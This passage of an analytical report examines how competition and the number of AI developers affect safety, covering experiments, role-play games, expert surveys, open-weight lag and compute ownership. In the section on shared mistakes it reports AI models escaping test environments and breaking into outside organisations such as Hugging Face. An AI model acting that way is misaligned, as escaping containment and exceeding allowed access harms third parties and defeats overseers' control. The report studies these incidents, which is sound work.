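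The researchers added the group with a 10 per cent maximum later, and its members chose Unsafe more often, 64.0 per cent of the time. (A figure caption in the paper reverses this difference.) The gap is only just statistically significant in a simple comparison, and not significant after adjusting for age, sex, nationality and appetite for risk. The three groups also played at different times and drew on different populations. South Africans made up 69 per cent of the 10 per cent group but 23 per cent of the 60 per cent group.

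The prize may explain why a higher maximum risk made so little difference. The table shows a player's expected earnings, calculated from the rules of the game, in a nine-round race against a rival who always chose Safe.

| Player's choices | 10% maximum risk | 60% maximum risk | 90% maximum risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Unsafe once, otherwise Safe | 109 | 103 | 99 |
| Always Unsafe | 109 | 49 | 12 |

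At 90 per cent risk, always choosing Unsafe is a very bad strategy, but choosing it once is very profitable because it turns a tie into a win with only a 10 per cent chance of a setback. The rival can restore the tie by also choosing Unsafe once, which leaves both players with more risk and no closer to winning. This race is an extreme case because a half-step lead wins the whole prize. If players had split the prize according to how far each had gone, the threat of a setback might have restrained them more.

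People did not play as game theory would suggest, either. Fernández Domingos and Han compared four simple strategies: always Safe, always Unsafe, and two that copy the rival's last move, one starting with Safe and the other with Unsafe. At the 90 per cent maximum, the only equilibrium among these is to start Safe and then copy, so two players using it would choose Safe throughout. At 60 per cent, two players in equilibrium would choose Unsafe throughout. Real players chose Unsafe slightly more than half the time in both groups.

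### Copying the rival and falling behind

The researchers' predictions were not supported, so they looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions that 338 people made from the second round onwards. The strongest pattern was that the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had chosen it in the previous round. For example, someone with a 45 per cent chance of choosing Unsafe after a Safe move by the rival would have a 66 per cent chance after an Unsafe one. People who chose Unsafe in the first round were also somewhat more likely to choose it later.

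The link with the rival's move is weaker in the type of analysis the researchers preregistered. After playing Safe themselves, players had about a third higher odds of choosing Unsafe if the rival had just chosen it, a difference that narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.057). This analysis adjusts for each pair's general tendency to play Unsafe, so some of the apparent copying may come from pairs in which both players happened to favour it. But two players who kept answering each other's Unsafe moves with their own would look like such a pair, so the adjustment may also hide some real copying.

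The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. In the fullest analysis, when both players had just chosen Safe, each extra step of lead lowered a player's odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. When both had just chosen Unsafe, the same estimates imply that each extra step raised those odds by about a fifth. The effect after both chose Safe is barely significant, and loses significance if the analysis leaves out players' first-round choices. The results are also hard to interpret because players get ahead by choosing Unsafe, so their position partly reflects their own habits. Fernández Domingos and Han warn against interpreting any of these patterns as causal.

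The rules also gave trailing players a reason to choose Unsafe other than fear of losing. Losers could not suffer a setback, so a player with no hope of catching up gained 1.4 points from every Unsafe choice at no risk. A trailing AI developer does face a risk, because its model can cause an accident even when another developer is ahead.

Each race had exactly two players, and a setback hurt only the player who suffered it. The experiment therefore can't show whether adding a third or tenth developer would make the others less careful, or how people behave when an accident would also harm their rivals and the public. *Modelling the Safety and Surveillance of the AI Race* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) uses an earlier model with the same basic set-up and predicts that unsafe play spreads to a wider range of conditions as teams are added, but the experiment didn't test this prediction.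 Nobody played without a rival, so the experiment also can't show how much competition itself raised the share of Unsafe choices.

Earlier experiments on tournaments and contests give some support to the idea that competition encourages risk-taking. In Fernández Domingos and Han's summary, people often take more risks when doing so improves their standing relative to others, when they are unlikely to win, or when the winner takes a larger share of the prize. The effects vary with the contest's rules, with gender and with whether someone has recently won or lost. These experiments support the models' results on decisiveness better than any claim about the number of competitors.

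### Role-played races

Intelligence Rising, a tabletop game about the development of advanced AI, gives players many more ways to compete than a game with only two buttons. Two teams play governments, usually those of the United States and China, and two play technology companies such as Microsoft or Tencent. On each turn, which represents two years, a team takes up to two political or business actions and divides its AI research among projects, including safety. It can keep its choices secret. A facilitator decides what happens next, often with the help of dice. Near the end, teams may deploy AI powerful enough to change society as much as farming or the steam engine did, and a dice roll determines whether it is safe.

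*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes what three facilitators saw in 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024. When research was public, the companies almost always raced. They spent a good deal of time telling governments how important safety was while often giving it low priority themselves. Companies aiming for the most advanced AI tended to leave safety research until the last moment, or tried to persuade governments to pay for it. In almost every game, the facilitator explicitly offered the team about to deploy its AI the option of waiting because of safety concerns, but no team ever took it.

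Ignorance doesn't explain this, because at least 39 of the games included people who worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so. Five took place at effective altruism conferences, where concern about the dangers of AI is widespread.

The game's design partly explains why no team waited. Its creators deliberately set it up so that companies race ahead unless governments act. The same people ran the games, judged the results of players' actions and wrote the paper. They completed a written record for only 17 of the 43 games, and mostly report patterns with words such as "often" and "usually" instead of counts. Players also have victory conditions to meet, and a bad outcome in the game harms no real people. After hours of racing, some may want to see how the story ends. I would therefore put little weight on the exact finding that no team waited, though it is notable how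 easily well-informed people justified going ahead.

Players were more careful at other points. In almost every game, at least one team advocated for safety. Some teams paused development before reaching the most advanced systems, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues say that this frequently led to better outcomes, though they describe such caution as "perhaps less realistic". An early pause may be easier to accept because a team still has time to catch up afterwards, whereas a team that waits when it is ready to deploy could lose to a rival.

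In simple race models, a team that falls behind can cut its precautions or accept defeat. In quite a few of the games, however, the side in second place launched a cyber or military attack to stop the leader from finishing. Several teams also often finished on the same turn, each with its own dice roll for safety, and one unsafe system was enough to spoil the ending. This is closer to Polborn's model, in which the least careful player sets the risk for everyone, than to a race with one winner. But the game's designers chose that rule, so it reflects their view of AI risk and is not evidence of how likely such an outcome is.

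Such games can show that a chain of events is plausible enough for informed people to act out, and they can reveal moves that a theorist has overlooked, but they do not measure how often those events would happen outside the game. The facilitators also did not compare two companies with six under otherwise identical rules, so the games, like the experiment, do not test the effect of more developers.

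### What experts estimate

Experts can consider factors that experiments and games leave out, such as regulation and the character of particular companies. A Delphi study collects experts' estimates anonymously, shows them one another's answers and reasons, and lets them revise. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-round Delphi study conducted between September and November 2025 with 272 experts from 37 countries.

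The study covered 24 risks, including "competitive dynamics", meaning a race between developers or states that makes them more likely to release unsafe systems. Experts rated only the risks in which they claimed expertise, dividing 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses or the global collapse of democracy.

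The 68 experts who rated competitive dynamics gave it an average severity of 3.49 out of 5, tied for the highest of any risk. They estimated a 16.6 per cent chance (95 per cent confidence interval 12.0 to 21.6) that it would cause catastrophic harm by 2030 if organisations and governments continued their existing practices. The estimate fell to about 7 per cent if companies and governments made pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the danger. The table compares competitive dynamics with three other highly rated risks.

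| Risk | Average severity (out of 5) | Chance of catastrophic harm by 2030, existing practices | Chance with pragmatic efforts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Centralisation of power | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |

The experts were therefore about as worried by AI concentrating power in a few hands as by competition, but they thought practical measures would reduce the risk from competition by more. The estimate for centralisation of power started higher and fell less, so the difference can't be due to starting points, which Saeri and colleagues caution may explain large falls. The comparison is only suggestive, because different (though probably overlapping) groups of experts rated the two risks and the confidence intervals under existing practices overlap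 heavily.

The 16.6 per cent figure is weak evidence that competition lowers safety. The experts' definition of the risk already included the idea that racing makes unsafe releases more likely, so a high rating does not confirm that idea. The experts were also not asked how the danger would change with more or fewer developers. In addition, the study's categories overlap. A dangerous model that a company released early to beat a rival could count under competitive dynamics, dangerous capabilities and weapons, so adding the percentages together could count the same risk more than once.

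People who claim expertise in AI races are also probably more worried about them than most. When everyone on the panel could choose three top concerns from the full list, competitive dynamics was not among the five most popular choices. The top two were weapons and cyberattacks (27 per cent of experts) and centralisation of power (24 per cent). Saeri and colleagues point out that specialists often give much higher probabilities to extreme events than skilled forecasters do. Only nine panel members reported working for a frontier AI company, so few had seen from the inside how such companies decide when a model is ready.

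The Delphi study is also not entirely independent of the other evidence. Alexander Saeri, who led it, co-wrote the paper on Intelligence Rising, and The Anh Han, who co-wrote the paper on the experiment, is among the Delphi study's many authors. This overlap doesn't make any of the findings wrong, but the three pieces of research are weaker evidence together than they would be if unconnected groups had produced them.

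### What AI companies have done

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards the company intends to apply as its models become more capable. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped a pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

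This is more direct evidence than any experiment, because a developer's safety policy now depends explicitly on its rivals' progress. The condition also fits *Racing to the precipice*, in which a leader's caution depends on the size of its lead. Because the leading American companies are so closely matched, Anthropic may rarely have a lead it would call significant.

However, a company can weaken a promise without making its products more dangerous. Two months after the change, Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from public release, even though its rivals were close behind. The new policy also requires safety roadmaps and risk reports, which could constrain the company in ways the old pledge did not. The change shows that competition affected what Anthropic was willing to promise, but showing that it also made the company's models less safe would require evidence about the testing and safeguards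 behind particular releases.

A safety policy can also be weak for reasons unrelated to rivals. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices* (Coggins et al., 2025) argues that OpenAI's framework does not bind the company in practice. A company that writes its own rules has an interest in keeping them flexible even if it has no competitors.

Companies that compete for some of the same customers also behave very differently. Anthropic, for example, restricts access to its most capable cybersecurity and biology tools, while developers of open-weight models give up control over who uses them. This suggests that competition alone doesn't determine how careful a developer is. A company's aims, its customers and its distance from the frontier presumably matter too, which makes it hard to attribute any one decision to competition.

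Competition can also reward caution. A company whose model leaks customer data or gives dangerous advice may lose sales, and dissatisfied customers have more alternatives when there are more rivals. The Delphi panel rated AI developers as moderately to highly vulnerable to most of the 24 risks. Saeri and colleagues attribute this to developers' exposure to lawsuits, reputational damage and regulation.

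The experiment left out the commercial value of reliability, since Unsafe always earned more per round. If players had received an extra 2 points from customers for each Safe choice, Safe would have earned more per round. But finishing half a step ahead won 100 points, so speed would often still have been the better strategy. In the 2019 model by Han and colleagues, developers caught being unsafe lose that round's earnings. This penalty similarly helps keep unsafe play uncommon when the final prize is distant, but often fails to when it is near. The commercial value of reliability is therefore likely to matter least when developers think a decisive breakthrough is close.

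Customers also reward only the kinds of safety they notice. A bank will pay for a model that rarely makes mistakes with its accounts. It has much less reason to pay extra for one that refuses to help a stranger design a biological weapon, since almost all of the harm would fall on other people. The Delphi panel's ratings fit this pattern, since the panel judged users and the wider public more vulnerable than developers to nearly every risk. So competition for customers could make AI more reliable in everyday use while doing little to prevent a catastrophe.

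## Independent decisions, accidents and the spread of models

Extra developers can add danger even if none of them is racing, because each one runs its own experiments, makes its own mistakes and decides for itself what to release. If one bad mistake could harm everyone, the chance that at least one developer makes it is what matters, and it usually grows with the number of developers.

### The arithmetic of accidents

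Suppose each developer has a 2 per cent chance of a serious accident every year, and accidents at different developers are unrelated. The probability that three developers all avoid one for a year is 0.98³, or about 0.941, so the chance of at least one accident is 5.9 per cent. With ten developers it is 18.3 per cent, the same as for a single developer over ten years. To bring the total back down to 2 per cent, each of the ten would have to cut its own risk to about 0.2 per cent.

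Accidents can also have a shared cause, such as a flaw in software that every developer uses. If all the danger came from shared causes, either every developer would have an accident in a given year or none would, so the chance of at least one accident would stay at 2 per cent however many developers there were. The "half shared" column in the table assumes a 1 per cent chance of an accident that affects every developer, plus a separate 1 per cent chance at each one.

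| Developers | All causes separate | Half shared | All causes shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 3 | 5.9% | 3.9% | 2.0% |
| 10 | 18.3% | 10.5% | 2.0% |

Shared causes may be less safe than the table suggests. Ten developers average 0.2 accidents a year in total in every column, but shared causes make the accidents happen together. The chance that three given developers all have an accident in the same year is 8 in a million if the causes are separate and 2 per cent if they are shared. If a single accident would be fatal to everyone, shared causes are better. But if developers that escape an accident can help to contain it, shared causes may be worse because they can make every developer fail at once.

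The calculation also assumes that each new developer adds its own 2 per cent risk. If risk depended only on the amount of risky work, and ten developers divided up the work that one would have done, the total risk would not rise. In practice, each frontier developer trains and tests its own models, so developers repeat much of the risky work.

Some developers are more careful than others. If nine developers each have an independent 1 per cent chance of an accident and a tenth has a 10 per cent chance, the chance of at least one accident is 17.8 per cent. Without the tenth, it would be 8.6 per cent. Closing the careless developer, or making it as careful as the others, would therefore reduce the risk far more than closing a careful one.

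### The unilateralist's curse

Developers also cause harm through deliberate acts that they believe are useful. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, studied acts that any member of a group can take alone and that affect everyone. One of their examples is the hydrogen bomb. Probably only four governments knew how it worked until the late 1970s, and all four kept it secret. Staff at an American magazine, *The Progressive*, then worked out the mechanism and published it because they thought secrecy was prolonging the Cold War. Releasing an AI model with dangerous skills could be an act of this kind.

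Suppose an act is harmful, with a true value to the world, *V*, of −1. Each judge estimates *V* with an independent random error, drawn from a normal distribution with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1. The judges all want what is best for everyone, so each acts only if its estimate is above zero. This happens when the error is greater than +1, which has a probability of 16 per cent. The probability that five judges all hold back is 0.84⁵, or about 0.42, so the chance that at least one acts is 58 per cent. With ten judges, it is 82 per cent.

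The harm in this example occurs because the most optimistic judge decides for everyone, even though nobody is selfish and the judges are right on average. The more judges there are, the further the highest estimate is likely to be above the truth. Auctions have the same problem, called the winner's curse, because the highest bidder has often overestimated what the item is worth.

Bostrom and colleagues propose three kinds of remedy. The judges can share their information and reasoning before anyone acts, although they may still disagree afterwards, and the information itself may be dangerous to share. If they cannot communicate, each can assume that it is the most optimistic judge and require a higher estimate of an act's value before taking it. In one version of the model, the true values of acts vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1, and the best threshold is 0.54 for two judges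 and 1 for four. With four judges, that threshold reduces the chance that someone takes the harmful act from 50 per cent to 9 per cent.

The third remedy is to leave the decision to a law, an institution or a vote, even if one disagrees with the result. American microbiologists did something similar in 1974, when they stopped research on recombinant DNA until scientists could discuss its safety. The pause lasted until the Asilomar conference of February 1975, where scientists agreed on guidelines for resuming the work.

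The table compares several decision rules, using the same errors as before.

| Who decides | Harmful act (value −1) goes ahead | Good act (value +1) does not happen |
|---|---|---|
| One judge | 16% | 16% |
| Any one of five can act alone | 58% | 0.01% |
| Any one of five can veto | 0.01% | 58% |
| Majority vote of five | 3% | 3% |
| Average of the five estimates | 1% | 1% |

A single developer is like a lone judge. This arrangement is much safer than letting five developers act freely, but it blocks about one good act in six, such as publishing a useful safety method or a warning, and makes five times as many mistakes as a majority vote. Bostrom and colleagues show the same weakness with a deliberately silly rule that lets the tallest person decide. The rule removes the group's tendency to act too often but does not protect against the tallest person's errors. Over ten separate decisions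 about harmful acts, a lone judge would have an 82 per cent chance of wrongly approving at least one, and there might be no one else who knows enough to notice.

Vetoes create the opposite problem, because the most pessimistic party decides. For example, each permanent member of the United Nations Security Council can block a resolution that all the others think would do good. If an agreement between AI developers required unanimous consent for every release, one developer could similarly block a release that all the others think would do good.

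The outcome of a vote depends on who can take part. Bostrom and colleagues note that people who judged an act harmful may never have gained the ability to take it, so a vote among those who can act would leave them out. This is a serious problem for AI, because most people running frontier developers decided that building frontier AI was worthwhile. A vote among them on whether to continue would exclude many of the people most likely to object.

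History also gives some reason to doubt the whole approach. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret American study of the Vietnam War, although most colleagues with access to them presumably thought this was wrong. In an earlier version of *The Unilateralist's Curse*, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) admitted that their principle might have required Galileo to obey the Catholic Church. They also worried that it would help already powerful groups act together. An essay called *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* builds on their concession that lone dissenters may have done more good than harm.

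They reply that people may remember successful dissenters better than harmful ones, and that past societies may have been so deferential that a little extra unilateral action helped. Whether or not unilateral action has helped overall, people survived past mistakes and could often correct them. History is therefore a poor guide to irreversible acts, where one wrong decision might outweigh many good ones.

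### What several developers can offer

The strongest reason to want several developers is that nobody knows which technical approach will make advanced AI safe. Suppose each approach has a 40 per cent chance of working, independently of the others. If five developers each try a different approach, the chance that at least one works is 92 per cent, but the chance that all five work is 1 per cent.

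Whether five developers are better than one therefore depends on what happens after the first success. The 92 per cent figure applies if the others adopt the working approach, or if the successful developer's AI can protect people from the rest. The 1 per cent figure applies if every developer goes ahead with its own approach and one failure is enough for a catastrophe. The first case seems more realistic for current models, whose failures people can usually contain, but less so as models become able to do damage faster than anyone can repair it. A single developer could also try several approaches, though its managers might drop an unfashionable one that a rival would have pursued.

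Developers can also learn from one another's failures. In July 2026, two of OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review its own tests, which showed that its Claude models had broken into three organisations. Without a rival's accident to prompt it, Anthropic might have taken longer to look. This works only if companies report their failures, and a company that fears lawsuits or lost customers has a reason not to report them.

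A third advantage is that one developer's error need not stop everyone's work. If a developer had to shut down its models after discovering a dangerous flaw, hospitals and security teams that relied on them could switch to another company's models, but only if those did not have the same flaw.

### When developers share their mistakes

In August 2026, Meta disclosed that one of its models had broken into another company's systems during a cybersecurity test. Pardesi and Dey (2026) report in *Meta AI model accesses internet to hack into a company* that Irregular, an outside contractor, had misconfigured the test and accidentally given the model internet access. Irregular said it was the "exact same" problem that Anthropic had disclosed a week earlier. In September, Google confirmed similar incidents. Willison (2026) notes that these happened in May, during a test that the same contractor ran.

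Constantin (2026) reports in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* that Irregular regards the breaches at Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta as a single issue. (OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face began differently, because the models in that case found their own way onto the internet.) For this type of failure, having four competing developers provided no more independence than having one. An estimate that treated their tests as separate would have understated the chance of all four going wrong together.

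One advantage of the shared supplier was that a single correction could protect all its clients. Irregular told the four companies about the problem in late July, but they informed the public separately, Google last. In August, Irregular would not tell Martin whether the flaw had affected any other clients (Martin, 2026, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*). Outsiders therefore could not know how many developers had made the same mistake.

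Shared methods and training data can create the same kind of dependence, though it is harder to see. Frontier developers train similar types of model on much of the same public text, and their staff read the same research. A standard safety test that misses a certain kind of deception will miss it at every company that uses the test. One company's model may also be a poor check on another's if both learned the same false belief.

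Shared errors also affect group decisions. If half of the variance in each judge's error in the five-judge example comes from a shared source, the chance that at least one judge takes the harmful act falls from 58 to 41 per cent, because the judges disagree less. But the chance that a majority approves it rises from 3 to 11 per cent, which removes much of the benefit of a vote.

### Copies that nobody can recall

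There are more decision-makers than developers. A company that runs a model on its own servers can ban a user, repair a safeguard or withdraw the model. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, explains that a developer permanently loses these options when it publishes a model's weights (its trained parameters), because users can remove the safeguards and nobody can recall or monitor the copies.

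Publication therefore involves the unilateralist's curse at two levels. Among developers with equally capable models, only one has to decide that publishing is a good idea. Everyone who downloads the model then decides separately how to use it. If 10,000 people each had an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of using it for something disastrous, the chance that at least one did so would be 63 per cent. The number of users is more worrying because some may not have the good intentions that the formal model of the curse assumes.

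Cost limits the number of users less than it once did. AISI estimated that a long simulated attack on a company network cost about $85 with Anthropic's closed Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, although the DeepSeek model did not get as far. The safeguards in these open-weight models hardly interfered with the tests.

A rival can also gain some of a closed model's abilities through distillation, which means training a new model on the closed model's answers. Researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 might be an illegal distillation of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.8. The claim is unproven, and Z.ai did not respond when asked about it, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). If a developer copies a model this way, the original company does not control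 the copy, which may repeat some of the original's mistakes. Distillation can therefore add another developer who makes its own decisions without adding an independent technical approach.

A thief gets the original model and has good reason to keep the theft secret, so the developer may wrongly believe that no one else has it. When several developers have similar models, a thief needs to succeed against only one. If the chance of success against each were an independent 20 per cent, a thief who tried three developers would have a 49 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. The true figure might be lower because the thief would have to divide their efforts. A single large project might also attract more determined thieves.

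### How far open-weight models lag behind

The lag between closed and open-weight models determines how long a closed developer's restrictions remain useful. If a company refuses to offer a dangerous skill and an open-weight model gains it six months later, the refusal has delayed access to that skill by about six months. Defenders can use the closed model during that time to find and repair weaknesses.

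Researchers made several estimates in 2026. For one of them, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) compared GLM-5.2 with earlier closed models. The newest estimate, in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, is for GLM-5.3, a later Z.ai model.

| Source | What it measured | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May | General capability, average since January | 4 months (6 on a stricter test) |
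| CAISI, July | General capability of GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July | Cyber capability of GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
| AISI, mid-2026 | Cyber capability of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October | Cyber capability of GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

The estimate in the first row depends heavily on what counts as catching up. For its main estimate, Epoch AI counted an open-weight model as having caught up unless the closed model was significantly better. The stricter test required the open-weight model to score higher. Epoch AI also thinks its estimate may be too short, because open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests and closed developers sometimes hold back their best models.

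AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months on cyber tasks through most of 2025, so its later result of four to seven months suggests that open-weight models were catching up. Epoch AI's longer estimate from October used different tests, so it does not prove that they have since fallen back. AISI's range reflects two kinds of test, with GLM-5.2 about four months behind on short tasks and nearly seven months behind on simulated attacks with many steps. AISI considers the second result weaker evidence because it used fewer simulations than short tasks.

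A lag in months also doesn't show how much more capable the leading models are. An open-weight model released in June that matches a closed model from February is four months behind, whether closed models improved a little or a lot in between. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in cyber capability that AISI had seen. AISI and CAISI later tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 together and found it the best open-weight model yet at offensive cyber tasks but still far behind the leading American models, The Decoder reported. Defenders may therefore have longer than the table suggests before open-weight models match the newest skills, though probably not many months longer.

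### The dispute over open release

Supporters of open release point out that users can run open models privately, adapt them to their needs and keep using them after the developer loses interest. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during the attack by OpenAI's models, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can help to stop millions more. In theory, if developers published everything immediately, none could keep a lead and the race between them would end.

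Open weights also help outside safety research. Researchers with the weights can examine the calculations that produce a model's answers and alter parts of the model to see what changes, which they cannot do if they can only send it questions. AISI depends on such access for some of its work. Independent researchers can also publish unwelcome findings without worrying that the developer will cut off their access. The short lag that concerns defenders helps researchers, because open models only a few months behind the frontier are close enough for the research to be relevant.

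Papadatos, of the safety organisation SaferAI, told The Next Web that Delangue's argument is overstated and that companies should not publish dangerous capabilities. He says attackers can change tactics in a week, which is faster than a hospital can adapt. An October study listed by Epoch AI supports his point about speed. It found that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update.

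This is a strong argument against publishing models with particularly dangerous skills, but a weak one against open release in general. Much safety research can use models without those skills, and a developer could give selected outside researchers access to the weights of a dangerous model without publishing them. These researchers would be less independent if the developer chose them rather than a public body. Restricted access is a weaker answer to Delangue's argument about defence, because small organisations also need strong tools and may not qualify.

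Government testing before release could help identify dangerous models. But Pardesi and Dey reported in August that the Trump administration had told developers its planned voluntary safety tests would not cover open-weight models, which a developer cannot withdraw after release.

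## Access to computing power

Anyone can download an open-weight model, but very few organisations could have trained it, mainly because they lack the compute. A frontier developer has to commit billions of dollars to chips before it knows what its next model will earn, and a handful of companies own most of the chips.

### The cost of entry

Training is a fixed cost, so a developer pays the same however many people use the finished model. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier et al., 2024) estimated that training GPT-4 cost $40 million in energy and wear on the hardware, and found that the cost of a frontier training run had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016. By July 2026, the most expensive run cost roughly ten times as much as GPT-4's, according to Poleg's *The price of the frontier*.

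The training run that produces a finished model is a small part of what a company spends on computing power for research and development. Most of the money goes on earlier work, including experiments, artificial training data and models that are never released. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, about 10 per cent of it on the final runs for released models. The share was 12 per cent at the Chinese developer Z.ai and 23 per cent at its competitor MiniMax. A newcomer that had to do all this earlier work itself would therefore need several times the cost of the final run.

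Building data centres is even more expensive. One gigawatt of capacity costs about $38 billion up front, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, and as much as $50 billion according to Nvidia's chief executive, The Information reports. OpenAI was using 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, which would have cost about $72 billion to build at the lower price. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their compute, so they make large regular payments rather than a large initial one. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

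A developer has to recover these costs from customers. Suppose it spends $10 billion a year on research and training, and keeps half of its revenue after paying to run its models for customers. It needs $20 billion of revenue a year to break even. If customers worldwide spend $100 billion a year on frontier models, the market can support at most five such developers. If the cost of research and training then doubles while the market grows by half, the limit falls to three. If the cost doubles while the market triples, the limit rises to seven.

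The market has grown very fast. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $47 billion by May 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026). But the cost of staying at the frontier depends on rivals' spending as well as on technology, and companies that earn more can spend more on their next model. A bigger market may therefore lead to more expensive models instead of more developers.

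Investors can cover losses for a while. In December 2025, Anthropic's optimistic projection for that year was a loss of $5.2 billion on revenue of $4.5 billion, according to figures Epoch AI took from The Information. Companies with less revenue find it harder to persuade investors that the losses will end. China's six leading AI firms together earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do.

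Developers also have to commit to compute before they know how much they will need. Anthropic's chief financial officer has said that small changes in weekly or monthly growth lead to a very wide range of outcomes one to two years later, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's CFO Reveals the Compute Gamble That Could Sink Any AI Company* (2026). A developer could go bankrupt if it orders too much and has to turn customers away if it orders too little. A large company with other sources of income can survive a bad guess more easily than a newcomer.

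Even a newcomer with enough money may struggle to get chips. *AI's compute wars* (Axios, April 2026) reported that the industry was not buying enough compute to meet demand, although the largest cloud companies expected to spend nearly $700 billion in 2026. Rental prices for AI chips rose by about 30 per cent in the first months of the year. Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, gets about half its data-centre revenue from its four or five largest customers, according to Epoch AI. Smaller buyers are therefore competing with them for a limited supply.

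### Who owns AI compute

In 2019, governments and universities owned most of the world's leading AI supercomputers. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025), which covers 500 such systems, reports that companies' share of total performance rose from under 40 per cent in 2019 to about 80 per cent in 2025. The public share fell from about 60 to 15 per cent. The largest system in March 2025 was xAI's Colossus, with 200,000 chips and an estimated hardware cost of $7 billion. The most expensive government systems had cost about $600 million each.

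About 75 per cent of the computing performance in the dataset was in the United States and 15 per cent in China. These figures are approximate because the dataset covers only 10 to 20 per cent of all AI supercomputer capacity. It probably covers public systems better than private ones, so companies' true share may be higher.

Epoch AI estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Google alone owned about a quarter, while all Chinese companies combined owned just over 5 per cent.

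Pilz and colleagues counted machines located in China, whereas Epoch AI's 5 per cent estimate counts chips that Chinese companies own, leaving out smuggled chips and any computing these companies rent abroad. The lower figure therefore does not mean that China's share has fallen by two-thirds. The gap between China and the United States is nevertheless very large. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* includes an estimate from November 2026 that a major Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has 7 per cent of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2, the largest AI data centre in the world.

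Compute is less concentrated among the developers that use it. The table gives December 2025 estimates from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip.

| Developer | Compute used (million H100s) | 90% range | Main source |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | Rented from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | Parent company |
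| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | Rented from Google and Amazon |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | Mostly parent company |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | Mostly its own data centres |

If these five were the only developers, the effective number of developers would be 4.5, close to the 5 that equal shares would produce. Together they used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. That was 38 per cent of the world's operating AI compute if 16 million H100-equivalents were running, or 51 per cent if installation delays meant that only 12 million were.

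Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20 per cent of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. A well-funded newcomer could in principle rent some of the rest, but other companies already use much of it for tasks such as choosing which posts and advertisements people see. The spare capacity may also shrink. If the two companies' combined share started at 20 per cent and grew by a third each year, it would reach about 40 per cent after two and a half years and about 80 per cent after five.

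### Cloud companies as suppliers, investors and rivals

Cloud companies make it easier for some developers to enter by helping to pay for their chips. In 2026, investors committed $34.5 billion in loans to buy Google-designed chips for Anthropic to lease. Broadcom, a chip company that profits from the sale of these chips, agreed to cover most of the possible losses on $30 billion of the loans if Anthropic stopped paying. The largest part of the supported debt, $24 billion, carries 5.75 per cent interest, while the unsupported part carries 8.5 per cent. On $24 billion, the difference comes to $660 million a year. The supported rate is lower partly because those lenders are also repaid first.

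Google gave similar support to data-centre projects for Anthropic that had raised about $15 billion in debt. Anthropic had announced its building plans when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion, so this kind of help can let a developer grow much faster than its own income would allow. This adds to the number of serious competitors, but it also gives the companies selling compute influence over which developers can compete.

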